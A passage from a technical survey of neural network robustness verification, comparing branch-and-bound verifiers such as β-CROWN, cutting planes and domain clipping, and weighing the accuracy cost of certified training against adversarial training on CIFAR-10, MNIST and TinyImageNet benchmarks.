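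| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv-4 | 46.0% | 54.0% | 58.5% | 59.5% | 60.5% | 63.5% |

On the MNIST network, one of 200 images remains undecided, which means PGD found no adversarial example and the verifier found no proof. On five of the six CIFAR-10 networks, two to ten images are undecided. On the sixth, CNN-B-Adv, 27 are undecided, more than on all the other networks combined. Some of these images may have adversarial examples that PGD missed, so even a perfect verifier might not reach the bound.

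The difficulty of verifying CNN-B-Adv depends on its training radius, not just its size. CNN-B-Adv-4 has the same architecture and nearly the same attack accuracy, but its gap is only 3 points, compared with 13.5 for CNN-B-Adv. It was trained with a wider radius, which makes proofs easier but lowers clean accuracy. Progress on CNN-B-Adv has slowed. Replacing SDP-FO with β-CROWN added almost 14 points, while the latest improvement, from 51.0% to 51.5%, amounts to one more verified image.

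### Many loose bounds instead of one tight one

All the verifiers listed after SDP-FO in the table combine branch and bound with fast linear bounds. A linear bound on the whole ball is usually looser than a semidefinite one, but it is fast enough to compute that a verifier can split the problem into many cases and bound each one. On the two-neuron network with margin 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the semidefinite relaxation gave a lower bound of 0.08, while linear bounds on three cases gave the exact minimum, 0.5.

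β-CROWN solved a problem that had made this combination inefficient. CROWN passes a linear function backwards through the network and ends with a bound of the form y ≥ wᵀx + c. Its minimum over the ball is easy to compute: wᵀx₀ + c − ε Σ|wᵢ|. When branch and bound fixes the sign of a neuron's input, CROWN can treat that neuron as linear, but it ignores the condition itself. It still takes the minimum over the whole ball, including images that do not belong to the case.

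Suppose that a search has reached the half of the two-input square where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, and that the backward pass gives

y ≥ 1 − x₁ − 0.5x₂.

The minimum of the right-hand side over the square is −0.5, at the corner (1, 1). This corner violates the condition x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, so it is irrelevant to the case. β-CROWN uses the condition by adding β(x₁ + x₂), where β is any non-negative number. The added term is never positive in this case, so the bound remains valid:

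y ≥ 1 − (1 − β)x₁ − (0.5 − β)x₂.

With β = 0.5, the minimum over the square rises to 0.5, and the case is finished.

In a full network, every split neuron gets its own multiplier, and the bound becomes

y ≥ (w + Pβ)ᵀx + qᵀβ + c for every β ≥ 0,

where β is now the list of multipliers, and the matrix P and vector q follow from the weights and the splits. The verifier improves the multipliers by gradient ascent on a graphics processor. It can stop after a few steps, because every non-negative choice gives a valid bound. If no image satisfies all the conditions of a case, the bound can grow without limit, which allows the verifier to recognise and discard the case.

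Wang and colleagues prove that the best multipliers give the same bound as a linear programme with the split conditions, provided the limits on the hidden neurons stay fixed. Older verifiers solved such programmes with general-purpose software. β-CROWN can also improve these limits while optimising the multipliers, and its bound can then be tighter than the linear programme's.

On 100 verification problems for a CIFAR-10 network, an older verifier based on linear programming examined about 1,000 cases per problem in 39 minutes on average, and 36% of the problems exceeded the one-hour limit. β-CROWN, using the same rule for choosing which neuron to split, examined about 510,000 cases in under four minutes, and 6% exceeded the limit. Part of the difference comes from hardware, since the older verifier ran on ordinary processors, but running on graphics processors was a main aim of β-CROWN.

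β-CROWN, which computes many quick bounds, also did better than SDP-FO in a direct comparison. Wang and colleagues took 100 random test images for each of two networks, MNIST CNN-A-Adv and CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv, and bounded the correct class's margin over the most likely wrong class. β-CROWN gave the tighter bound on every image with three minutes per image, while SDP-FO needed about three hours.

Cutting planes improve the bound in each case. A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that holds for every real input but excludes some of the impossible points a relaxation allows. In the two-neuron network, let a and b be the outputs of the two ReLUs. On the square, a + b never exceeds 2, but the triangle relaxation allows a = b = 1.5. Adding a + b ≤ 2 excludes that point and proves y ≥ 0.5 without splitting. Because such an inequality links several neurons, it can give a tighter bound than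 the limit for relaxations that treat each neuron alone.

Useful inequalities are hard to find in a large network. In the tests above, GCP-CROWN used cuts from a solver for mixed-integer programming, a general method for optimisation problems with yes-or-no choices. BICCOS infers cuts from the branch-and-bound search. When the search proves that a combination of signs cannot lead to a counterexample, BICCOS can turn that fact into an inequality and use it in other cases. With the cuts, verified accuracy rose most on CNN-A-Mix, from 41.5% to 48.0%, and least on CNN-A-Adv-4, from 46.0% to 48.5%.

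Domain clipping, the method in Clip-and-Verify, tightens the limits on the hidden neurons. These limits determine how loose each triangle is. Verifiers usually keep the limits they computed at the start, because there are far more hidden neurons than outputs and recomputing all their limits in every case takes too long. But each split excludes part of the ball, so the old limits may be much too wide for what remains.

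Suppose x₁ and x₂ each lie in [−1, 1], and a split restricts one neuron's input, x₁ + x₂ + 1, to be zero or negative. Since x₂ is at least −1, x₁ cannot exceed 0, and by symmetry neither can x₂. Both therefore lie in [−1, 0]. Another neuron's input, x₁ + 0.5x₂, now ranges from −1.5 to 0 instead of −1.5 to 1.5, so that neuron is stable and the search does not need to split it.

In what Zhou and colleagues call relaxed clipping, the verifier keeps the linear functions from the first pass that bound each hidden neuron and only re-evaluates them on the smaller box. On a network with three hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, the same sizes as in CNN-A, this takes about 0.3 seconds per case, compared with about 10 seconds for a full recomputation.

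The other method, complete clipping, uses the split condition directly for each selected neuron. In the example, the largest value of x₁ + 0.5x₂ with x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1 is −0.5, which is tighter than the 0 from the smaller square. With one condition, the bound is a piecewise linear function of a single multiplier, so the verifier can find the best value exactly by sorting the points where the slope changes. With several conditions, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. Complete clipping takes more computation, so the verifier applies it only to the neurons that seem most likely to improve the final bound.

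Clipping and cutting planes provide some of the same gains. When Zhou and colleagues added clipping to β-CROWN, verified accuracy rose by 3 percentage points on the MNIST network and by 2 on CNN-B-Adv. Adding it to BICCOS, which already uses cutting planes, gained at most one point on any of the seven networks. Clipping can have a much greater effect on other problems, such as a control engineering benchmark where the search splits the input region instead of the neurons. There, complete clipping reduced the total number of cases from 142 million to 5.3 million.

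### How weak the linear bounds were

The improvement since 2020 looks largest against the linear relaxation in the SDP-FO paper, which verified only 2.2% on CNN-B-Adv. Wang and colleagues obtained 21.5% on the same network with CROWN, a simple linear method that took half a second per image. The other networks that both papers tested with linear bounds show the same pattern:

| Network | Linear bounds, Dathathri and colleagues | Linear bounds, Wang and colleagues | SDP-FO |
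|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Mix | 5.8% | 23.5% | 39.6% |
| CNN-A-Mix-4 | 26.8% | 38.0% | 47.8% |
| CNN-B-Adv | 2.2% | 21.5% | 32.8% |
| CNN-B-Adv-4 | 20.4% | 43.5% | 46.0% |

The discrepancy remains unexplained. The different test images cannot account for it, since attack accuracy was almost the same on both samples. One conjecture is that the linear methods used different limits for the hidden neurons. Tighter limits clearly improved SDP-FO's result on a fully connected MNIST network, and linear bounds are sensitive to the same limits.

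The semidefinite relaxation's advantage depends on the linear baseline used for comparison. On CNN-B-Adv, it verified fifteen times as many images as the weaker linear baseline, but only about one and a half times as many as the stronger one. On CNN-A-Adv-4, CROWN alone verified 41.5%, slightly more than SDP-FO's 40.0%. SDP-FO's clearest success is on the MNIST network at radius 0.3, where it verified 43.4% and CROWN verified 1.0%. The later gains do not depend on the disputed baseline, since search, cuts and clipping together added 30 points to CROWN's 21.5% on CNN-B-Adv.

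### Deeper networks

The results are very different for CNN7, the seven-layer architecture that most certified-training papers use. At 2/255, Mao and colleagues' PGD-trained CNN7 had higher accuracy under attack than any CIFAR-10 network in the SDP-FO benchmark, but its verified accuracy was about zero.

That figure comes from only ten images. If they were a random sample, the result would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a verified accuracy of up to about 26%, which is still far below both the attack accuracy and the 51.5% now proved for CNN-B-Adv. At the harder radius of 8/255, the verifier certified none of 500 images for De Palma's adversarially trained teacher.

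Faster search has not solved this, probably because it can fix the signs of too few neurons along each path. Half a million cases is about 2¹⁹, so a search that split every case evenly would fix only about 19. Real searches are uneven and can go much deeper where it helps. But if thousands of unstable neurons each add a little error to the bound, fixing a few dozen of them leaves most of the error in place. Branch and bound works well when the first bound is already close to zero, and adversarial training does not ensure that it is.

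Greater depth also made verification harder on smaller networks. Wang and colleagues tested fully connected MNIST networks with 100 neurons per layer on 1,000 images. β-CROWN verified 69.9% of the images with five layers, compared with an attack bound of 84.2%, and 62.0% with eight layers, compared with a bound of 82.0%. These gaps between the verified share and the attack bound are much wider than for any CNN-A network in the SDP-FO benchmark, although CNN-A has far more neurons, so neuron count is a poor guide to how much of a network's robustness a verifier can prove.

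### Results from the verification competition

The annual VNN-COMP competition is a useful check on these results because its organisers run all the tools themselves. The research papers are less independent of each other. Huan Zhang, for example, co-wrote the papers on β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, BICCOS and Clip-and-Verify, and all four methods are now part of the verifier α,β-CROWN.

α,β-CROWN won the main track in 2026 with 2,344.0 of a possible 2,400 points. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6, followed by PyRAT with 1,813.6 and NeuralSAT with 1,725.5. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It also relies on fast bounds and a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors. Ladner and colleagues note that such methods again performed best, as in the previous year.

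The overall scores are a poor measure of how verifiers perform on verification-agnostic networks, because the contest covers applications from aircraft collision avoidance to power grids and includes many networks with certified training. Results on the separate test sets for image classifiers are more informative, but interpreting them requires knowing how the networks were trained.

The CIFAR-100 set, for example, has two deep residual networks, which contain shortcuts that carry values past some of the layers. One is almost identical to the standard ResNet-18. Both are much larger than the networks from the SDP-FO paper, but their developers used CROWN bounds during training, so they are not verification-agnostic. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the set and filtered out images that CROWN alone can verify. Of the 200 problems, α,β-CROWN proved robustness in 127, found counterexamples in 33,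 and left 40 unsettled.

On the TinyImageNet set, which uses a similar residual network and similar filtering, α,β-CROWN proved 139 of 200 properties and found 38 counterexamples. Because of the filtering, these proportions are not verified accuracies on ordinary test images. They do show how much the search contributes, since SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that uses attacks and linear bounds without branch and bound, proved none of the CIFAR-100 properties.

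Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of clipping on earlier versions of these sets. Adding clipping to BICCOS raised the number of verified properties from 121 to 131 on CIFAR-100 and from 138 to 144 on TinyImageNet. On 72 CIFAR-10 problems with smaller residual networks, the number rose from 63 to 64. These improvements are larger than most of those on the SDP-FO networks, where there was little room left to improve.

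A set of vision transformers comes closer to testing verification-agnostic networks. Transformers compare different parts of an image through products and other nonlinear operations, which are harder to bound than ReLUs. The competition's version has two transformers for CIFAR-10, tested at a radius of 1/255. Their developers trained one with only PGD and the other with PGD and an interval loss weighted at 0.01. The problems exclude images that PGD can attack or that simple linear bounds can verify. Zhou and colleagues verified 59% of the remaining problems with β-CROWN and 61% after adding clipping. The transformers have only two and three layers and a clean accuracy of about 60%, so the result does not show that verifiers can handle transformers of practical size.

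The 2026 competition added a set called "challenging certified training". Konstantin Kaulen trained its six CNN7 networks with MTL-IBP, which mixes an adversarial loss with an interval loss. Although these networks were trained for verification, unlike Mao and colleagues' PGD-trained network, they can still be difficult to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 14.33% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for a wide CNN7 at 2/255, and on 6.58% for the standard-width version.

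Kaulen chose 60 problems from the six networks according to how long α,β-CROWN had taken on them, including 18 that it had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds. In the competition, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. Vibecheck settled 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples but no proofs. The results show that stronger search is still useful for networks trained to be verifiable, but they do not measure how well certified training works, because the set deliberately overrepresents hard images.

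### When a tighter bound beats search

All the results so far are for ℓ∞ perturbations. Searching through many linear bounds works much less well for ℓ₂ perturbations, whose size is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes.

This is because the permitted images form a round ball, while linear verifiers keep a separate range for each hidden neuron, and these ranges form a box. If the two-neuron network's input lies in a disc of radius 1, the inputs to its ReLUs, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, together fill a disc of radius √2. Their separate ranges form a square around that disc, with corners at distance 2 from the centre. In n dimensions, the corners of such a box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball.

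SDP-CROWN (2025) reduces this error by also confining the neurons' inputs to an ellipsoid, a stretched ball. But its ellipsoids must be aligned with the axes, and multiplying by a weight matrix usually tilts them. If two neurons receive nearly equal inputs, such as x₁ and x₁ + 0.1x₂, the possible pairs of inputs form a thin, tilted ellipse. An axis-aligned ellipse that contains it has to be wide in both directions, so it includes many impossible pairs.

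This matters less for networks with Lipschitz regularisation, a form of training that limits how strongly the output can respond to a change in the input. SDP-CROWN's rise from 2.5% to 63.5% was on such a network, with 65,000 neurons. Multiplying upper limits on how much each layer can stretch a change already verified 47.5% there, so the result was weaker evidence about verification-agnostic networks than it seemed.

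Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the tilted shape in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*. Their method describes the inputs to a layer as the set of all Wx + b, where W and b are the layer's weights and constants and x lies in an ellipsoid from the previous layer. This description is exact at the first layer. It also lets the slopes of the linear bounds adapt to the new shape, while the earlier version took them from a method designed for boxes.

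Using this description directly would require a certain matrix to have no negative eigenvalues, a semidefinite condition that takes a lot of computation to handle. Chiu and colleagues replace it with a simpler test that is sufficient but not necessary. A symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalues if each diagonal entry is at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. The method rescales the matrix's rows and columns to make this test less strict. In a convolutional layer, each neuron depends on a small patch of the image, so most entries of the matrix are zero and the test is quick.

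Tests of the method used five networks trained without Lipschitz regularisation, including two from the SDP-FO benchmark. The CNN-small networks have the same layout as CNN-A, and "ordinary" and "adversarial" describe how they were trained. Every verifier that used search had 150 seconds per image.

| Network and ℓ₂ radius | BICCOS, with search | SDP-CROWN (2025) | New method, no search | New method, with search | Attack bound |
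|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-small, ordinary, 0.15 | 30.5% | 42.0% | 69.0% | 86.5% | 98.0% |
| MNIST CNN-small, adversarial, 0.25 | 3.5% | 33.0% | 90.5% | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-small, ordinary, 8/255 | 25.0% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv, 32/255 | 13.5% | 9.0% | 39.5% | 49.0% | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv-4, 32/255 | 13.5% | 14.5% | 37.5% | 42.0% | 53.0% |

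The new method without search improved on SDP-CROWN by 17 to 57.5 points on the five networks in the table, which were trained without Lipschitz regularisation, but by only 2 to 11.5 points on nine networks trained with it. This difference supports the explanation that tilted ellipsoids had been the main obstacle on networks trained without the regularisation.

On CNN-A-Adv, BICCOS verified 48.5% for ℓ∞ changes of 2/255, close to the attack bound, but only 13.5% for ℓ₂ changes of 32/255. A single tight bound verified almost three times as much as BICCOS in the ℓ₂ test, so the advantage of searching with many quickly computed bounds depends on how loose each one is. Adding search to the tighter bound raised the result by another 9.5 points, so tightening bounds and adding search complement each other.

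The figures for ordinary training are unusually high. On MNIST, the new method verified 86.5% on a network with no adversarial training, but only against small changes. An ℓ₂ radius of 0.15 allows one pixel to change by 0.15, or all 784 pixels to change by about 0.005 each. Many MNIST tests use an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, which allows all the pixels to change by 0.1 at once, an ℓ₂ distance of 2.8. Ordinary training can make a network robust to very small changes, and a sufficiently tight verifier can now prove much of that robustness.

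## How much accuracy each route gives up

Verifiers can now prove most of the robustness of small adversarially trained networks, but almost none of the robustness of deeper ones, which are usually more accurate. A developer who needs proofs therefore has to give up some accuracy, either by using a smaller network or by training for verification. Measuring the lost accuracy requires comparing networks that differ only in how they were trained.

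### One architecture, trained every way

Mao and colleagues made this comparison by training the seven-layer CNN7 with ordinary training, two kinds of adversarial training and six kinds of certified training, all in one software library. They tuned every method systematically because earlier papers had mostly quoted each other's results, which came from different verifiers and time limits.

The table compares ordinary training, adversarial training with PGD, and MTL-IBP, which mixes an attack loss with an interval loss. MTL-IBP had the highest verified accuracy of the six certified methods on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, and was within 0.05 percentage points of the best on MNIST. The table has no column for the PGD networks' verified accuracy because the verifier certified none of the first ten images in any of the four settings.

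| Dataset and radius | Clean, ordinary | Clean, PGD | Clean, MTL-IBP | Attack, PGD | Attack, MTL-IBP | Verified, MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50% | 99.43% | 98.74% | 93.83% | 94.55% | 93.90% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27% | 88.67% | 78.82% | 72.41% | 67.69% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27% | 78.71% | 54.28% | 35.93% | 36.02% | 35.41% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96% | 46.78% | 35.97% | 33.16% | 28.49% | 27.73% |

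Certified training lowers clean accuracy by less than one point on MNIST, even though each pixel may change by almost a third of its full range. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it lowers clean accuracy by 37 points, and the resulting network misclassifies almost half of the unaltered photographs.

### The price of robustness and the price of proof

Part of this loss comes from making the network robust at all, since adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. The rest comes from making the robustness provable. Subtracting the clean accuracies in the table gives a rough estimate of each part:

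| Dataset and radius | Robustness loss (ordinary to PGD) | Verifiability loss (PGD to MTL-IBP) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.1 points | 0.7 points | 0.8 points |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2.6 points | 9.9 points | 12.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 12.6 points | 24.4 points | 37.0 points |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 1.2 points | 10.8 points | 12.0 points |

Making the network verifiable accounts for most of the accuracy loss in every row, including about two thirds of it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, giving up this accuracy does not make the network noticeably more resistant to attack. At 2/255, the MTL-IBP network's accuracy under attack is 4.7 percentage points lower than the PGD network's, and at 8/255 the two are almost equal.

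At 8/255, each network classifies about 36 of every 100 test images correctly under attack. Without an attack, the PGD network classifies another 43 correctly, and the MTL-IBP network another 18. The PGD network's extra clean accuracy is therefore valuable for a system that rarely faces an attacker, but much less so for one under constant attack.

These figures depend on the particular networks compared, not just on the tasks. Mao and colleagues tuned the certified methods for verified accuracy and treated any gain in clean accuracy as a bonus, so different settings would give a smaller verifiability loss and usually fewer proofs. Better training can also reduce the loss. De Palma's distilled students have the same architecture as their adversarially trained teachers, so the loss can be calculated the same way. In one run, the student's clean accuracy was 6.7 points below the teacher's on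 CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 3.4 points below on TinyImageNet. At 8/255, the difference was still 23 points.

Clean accuracy also doesn't capture some of the practical effects of certified training. Mao and colleagues tested their MNIST networks on digits with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, that were absent from the training data. Certified training usually gave higher accuracy on these images than ordinary training, but lower accuracy when the brightness changed. Results for the CIFAR-10 networks were similar. A developer who expects blurred or noisy pictures may therefore lose less accuracy than they would on clean ones.

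### What a perfect verifier could gain

If a verifier could settle every image, it could certify the PGD networks up to their accuracy under attack at most, and nobody would have to accept the verifiability loss.

The next table compares this limit with the verified accuracy of MTL-IBP. It also includes EDAC, a stronger form of adversarial training.

| Dataset and radius | Verified, MTL-IBP | Limit for PGD network | Limit for EDAC network |
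|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.90% | 93.83% | 95.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.41% | 72.41% | 72.42% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.41% | 35.93% | 42.48% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 27.73% | 33.16% | 33.16% |

At 2/255, using the PGD network with a perfect verifier could raise verified accuracy by at most 8 points over MTL-IBP, and would raise clean accuracy by 9.9 points. At 8/255, verified accuracy could rise by at most half a point, which is about the variation between training runs. Clean accuracy would still rise by 24.4 points, so nearly all the benefit would be on unperturbed images. On MNIST, the PGD network could not match MTL-IBP's verified accuracy, even with a perfect verifier.

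The half-point limit at 8/255 is due more to this particular PGD network than to adversarial training in general. The EDAC network has almost the same clean accuracy, 78.95%, but withstands attack on 42.48% of the images, which raises the possible gain to 7 points. De Palma's CNN7 teacher for this radius, which was trained with PGD itself, reached a similar 41.62% under AutoAttack. A perfect verifier would therefore add several points of verified accuracy at 8/255, provided the developer also used a good adversarial training method.

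All these limits may be too high, because attacks can miss adversarial examples. A perfect verifier would also help the certified networks a little. The MTL-IBP network at 2/255 has a gap of 3.3 points between its verified accuracy and its accuracy under attack, and a better verifier might prove some of the images in that gap robust. For the MTL-IBP network at 8/255, the gap is only 0.6 points, so better verification can raise its verified accuracy very little, and further progress has to come from training.

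Current verifiers fall far short of these limits on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, De Palma could certify the teacher on only six of the first 500 test images (1.2%), although the teacher withstood AutoAttack on 73.26% of the full test set. The student reached 64.4% certified accuracy on the same 500 images.

On TinyImageNet, by contrast, the verifier certified the adversarially trained teacher on 17.4% of the 500 images, compared with 32.6% for the student. This does not contradict the result of Mao and colleagues, because at a true rate of 17.4%, a random sample of ten images would include no certified ones about 15% of the time. Adversarial training alone seems to leave a useful share of images verifiable at a radius as small as 1/255, even in a seven-layer network.

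### The best verified network without certified training

A developer can avoid certified training today by choosing a network small enough for current verifiers. The most accurate CIFAR-10 network in the SDP-FO benchmark is CNN-B-Adv, which is adversarially trained. Its clean accuracy is 80.3%, and the method of Zhou and colleagues verified 51.5% at 2/255. Certified training with MTL-IBP gave CNN7 a clean accuracy of 78.82% and a verified accuracy of 64.41%. CNN-B-Adv is 1.5 points more accurate on clean images, but its verified accuracy is about 13 points lower.

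The two networks differ in architecture and in the samples used to test them. The clean accuracy of CNN-B-Adv comes from 500 images and its verified accuracy from 200, while the MTL-IBP figures cover all 10,000 test images. With 200 images, sampling error could move the 51.5% by about seven points in either direction, which is not enough to explain the 13-point gap.

CNN-B-Adv withstands attack on only 65.0% of the 200 images, so even a verifier that proved it robust on all of those would only bring its verified accuracy level with MTL-IBP's. CNN-B-Adv-4, with 72.0% clean and 60.5% verified accuracy, is worse than MTL-IBP on both measures. To beat certified training, the post-hoc approach needs both a more robust network, such as the CNN7 trained with PGD, and a verifier that can handle it.

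### Comparing whole trade-off curves

A single pair of clean and verified accuracies gives little information about a method that can trade one for the other. If one paper uses settings that favour clean accuracy and another uses settings that favour verified accuracy, their results don't show which method is better. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared Pareto fronts. A method's Pareto front is the set of tried settings that no other tried setting beats on one measure while at least matching on the other.

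They searched for these fronts automatically, starting with random settings. A statistical model used the results so far to predict the clean and verified accuracy of untried settings, and the search then tried the one expected to extend the front the most. They ran three searches of 100 settings each for every method on each benchmark. Branch and bound would have taken too long at every step, so they estimated verified accuracy with fast bounds during the search and ran α,β-CROWN, with up to 1,000 seconds per image, only on settings from the resulting front.

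The table compares Mao and colleagues' single results with points that Kaulen and colleagues selected from their fronts. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by verified accuracy.

| Dataset and radius | Method | Mao and colleagues | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Intervals | 67.49% / 55.99% | 69.18% / 55.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.60% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
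| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 80.15% / 64.44% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 79.87% / 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Intervals | 48.51% / 35.28% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 48.25% / 32.59% | 52.47% / 34.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 52.71% / 35.34% | 56.06% / 34.26% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28% / 35.41% | 54.18% / 35.27% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Intervals | 26.77% / 19.82% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
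| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 30.58% / 20.96% | 42.10% / 27.42% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 35.97% / 27.73% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

At the small radii, much of the apparent accuracy loss came from poor tuning. Another SABR setting on the CIFAR-10 front reached 81.96% clean and 64.11% verified accuracy, beating CNN-B-Adv on both. Its clean accuracy is 6.7 points below the PGD network's, compared with 9.9 in the original estimate, and its verified accuracy is 0.3 points below the MTL-IBP figure used for that estimate. On TinyImageNet, SABR reduces the verifiability loss from 10.8 to 4.7 points, again with nearly the same verified accuracy.

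CROWN-IBP improved the most at 2/255, gaining almost nine points of clean accuracy and four of verified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues found that it works best when training shifts gradually from the clean loss to the verified loss, a step that later recipes had dropped as unnecessary. But only SABR and MTL-IBP contributed to the combined front at this radius. SABR was stronger at high clean accuracy, and MTL-IBP reached the highest verified accuracy by a small margin.

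The search may have missed some good settings because it relied on the fast bounds. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the fast bounds' ranking of the ten settings on the front had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with the ranking from branch and bound, where 1 means identical order. At 8/255, the correlation was above 0.8 for every method.

### The lack of progress at the larger radius

At 8/255, all four methods contributed to the combined front, including plain interval training. One interval-trained network reached 52.59% clean and 35.09% verified accuracy, while a SABR network reached 54.93% clean and 34.96% verified accuracy. Newer losses thus gained about two points of clean accuracy over well-tuned interval training. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that results at larger radii have improved only marginally since interval-based training began, and urge researchers to concentrate on those radii.

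Certified methods also tend to fail on the same images. When Mao and colleagues compared six certified networks at 8/255, 52% of the test images were certified for none of them and 23% for all six. If the networks had failed independently, those shares would have been about 8% and 0.2%. The team suggests that some images are intrinsically harder than others. If so, small changes to the training loss will mostly affect whether a few borderline images are certified.

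### Tuning on the test images

Researchers in this field usually tune their settings on the test images, which also makes published results look better than they are. Retraining a network with identical settings can change its accuracy by around half a percentage point, so a search through hundreds of settings will tend to pick some that did well on the test images by chance. Their scores will overstate how well the method works on new images.

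Kaulen and colleagues also tuned on the test images in their main comparison, to keep their results comparable with earlier work, and then tested the effect of doing so. They repeated the searches on CIFAR-10, choosing the settings on a held-out fifth of the training images and measuring the results on the test set. The fronts tuned on the test images were better everywhere at 2/255 for all four methods, and almost everywhere at 8/255. They conclude that earlier evaluations had substantially overestimated performance. Some of the difference may arise because holding images out can leave fewer to train on.

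The main results also involved some luck. When the team retrained each selected network with three random seeds, some settings on the front were worse than others on both measures, so the team counts only differences of more than half a point as significant. By that standard, the half-point that a perfect verifier could gain on the PGD network at 8/255 is hardly distinguishable from zero, as are most differences in verified accuracy between the certified methods at that radius.

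The tables probably overestimate accuracy more for certified training than for adversarial training, because the certified methods have more settings to tune. Certified training may therefore give up somewhat more accuracy than the tables show.

### Larger networks and synthetic images

CNN7 is small by the standards of adversarial training. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack and other strong attacks. WideResNet-94-16, a 94-layer network, leads its CIFAR-10 ranking at 8/255, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under attack. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack for a vision transformer that the leaderboard does not list.

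The best verified accuracies for ReLU networks at this radius are around 35% or 36%, less than half these attack accuracies, and the clean accuracies of those networks are about 40 points lower. De Palma notes that networks designed to limit how fast the output can change with the input do better than ReLU networks on this benchmark.

Extra training data explains much of the leaders' advantage over CNN7. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and the leading WideResNet also trained on 300 million synthetic ones. Wu and colleagues measured the effect by training a smaller transformer on different mixtures of real and model-generated images. With real images alone, it had a clean accuracy of 77.16% and withstood a PGD attack on 56.85% of the test images. When 90% of the training images were synthetic, these figures rose to 94.40% and 73.77%. The extra data improved both accuracy and robustness,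 so protection at 8/255 does not always entail the 12.6-point robustness loss measured with CNN7.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, estimated this loss by comparing each network on the leaderboard with an ordinarily trained network of the same or a similar architecture. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the loss averaged 7.6 points across 96 networks and 7.9 points across the 41 with an exact match. On CIFAR-100 at the same radius, it averaged 17.5 points overall and 14 points among exact matches. Robustness may therefore still reduce accuracy substantially on tasks with more classes, even when no proof is required.

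RobustBench also lists one network with certified training, a five-layer CROWN-IBP model from 2020, in 92nd place. Its clean accuracy of 44.73% is the lowest of all the entries, and newer certified networks would also rank near the bottom. However, stronger attacks can still lower the other networks' scores. The second-placed network's score has already fallen from 75.28% to 73.10% this way, and another network's fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. For the CROWN-IBP network, 32.24% of the test images are proven robust and 32.64% withstand attack, so no future attack can lower its score by more than 0.4 points.

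## Why the loosest bounds train the best networks, and whether the accuracy loss is inherent

Training CNN7 to be verifiable lowers its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by several percentage points at 2/255 and by more than 20 at 8/255. Researchers repeatedly found that training with interval bounds, the loosest relaxation, usually led to higher verified accuracy than training with tighter relaxations, even though tighter relaxations certify more images on a finished network. This conflicts with an obvious explanation for the drop in clean accuracy, that the interval bounds in the training loss are too loose, because tighter bounds should then train better networks.

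### The paradox in numbers

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues measured both effects in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*. To measure tightness, they ran five relaxations on the same normally trained MNIST network, plotted the share of images each certified at radii from 0 to 0.07, and computed the area under each curve. They then trained the same architecture with each relaxation and certified the resulting network at radius 0.3 with the same relaxation.

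| Relaxation | Tightness on the ordinary network | Verified accuracy after training with it |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN with interval limits for hidden neurons | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ (equivalent to Wong and Kolter's bounds) | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

hBox keeps exact linear formulas for the neurons and falls back on plain intervals only for unstable ReLUs. Intervals also came first in four of the five other combinations of dataset and network that the team tried.

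The paradox depends on the radius. At a radius of 0.1 on MNIST, a fully connected network trained with DeepZ had a verified accuracy of 92.5%, compared with 89.5% for one trained with intervals. Jovanović and colleagues report that the paradox rarely appears at such small radii.

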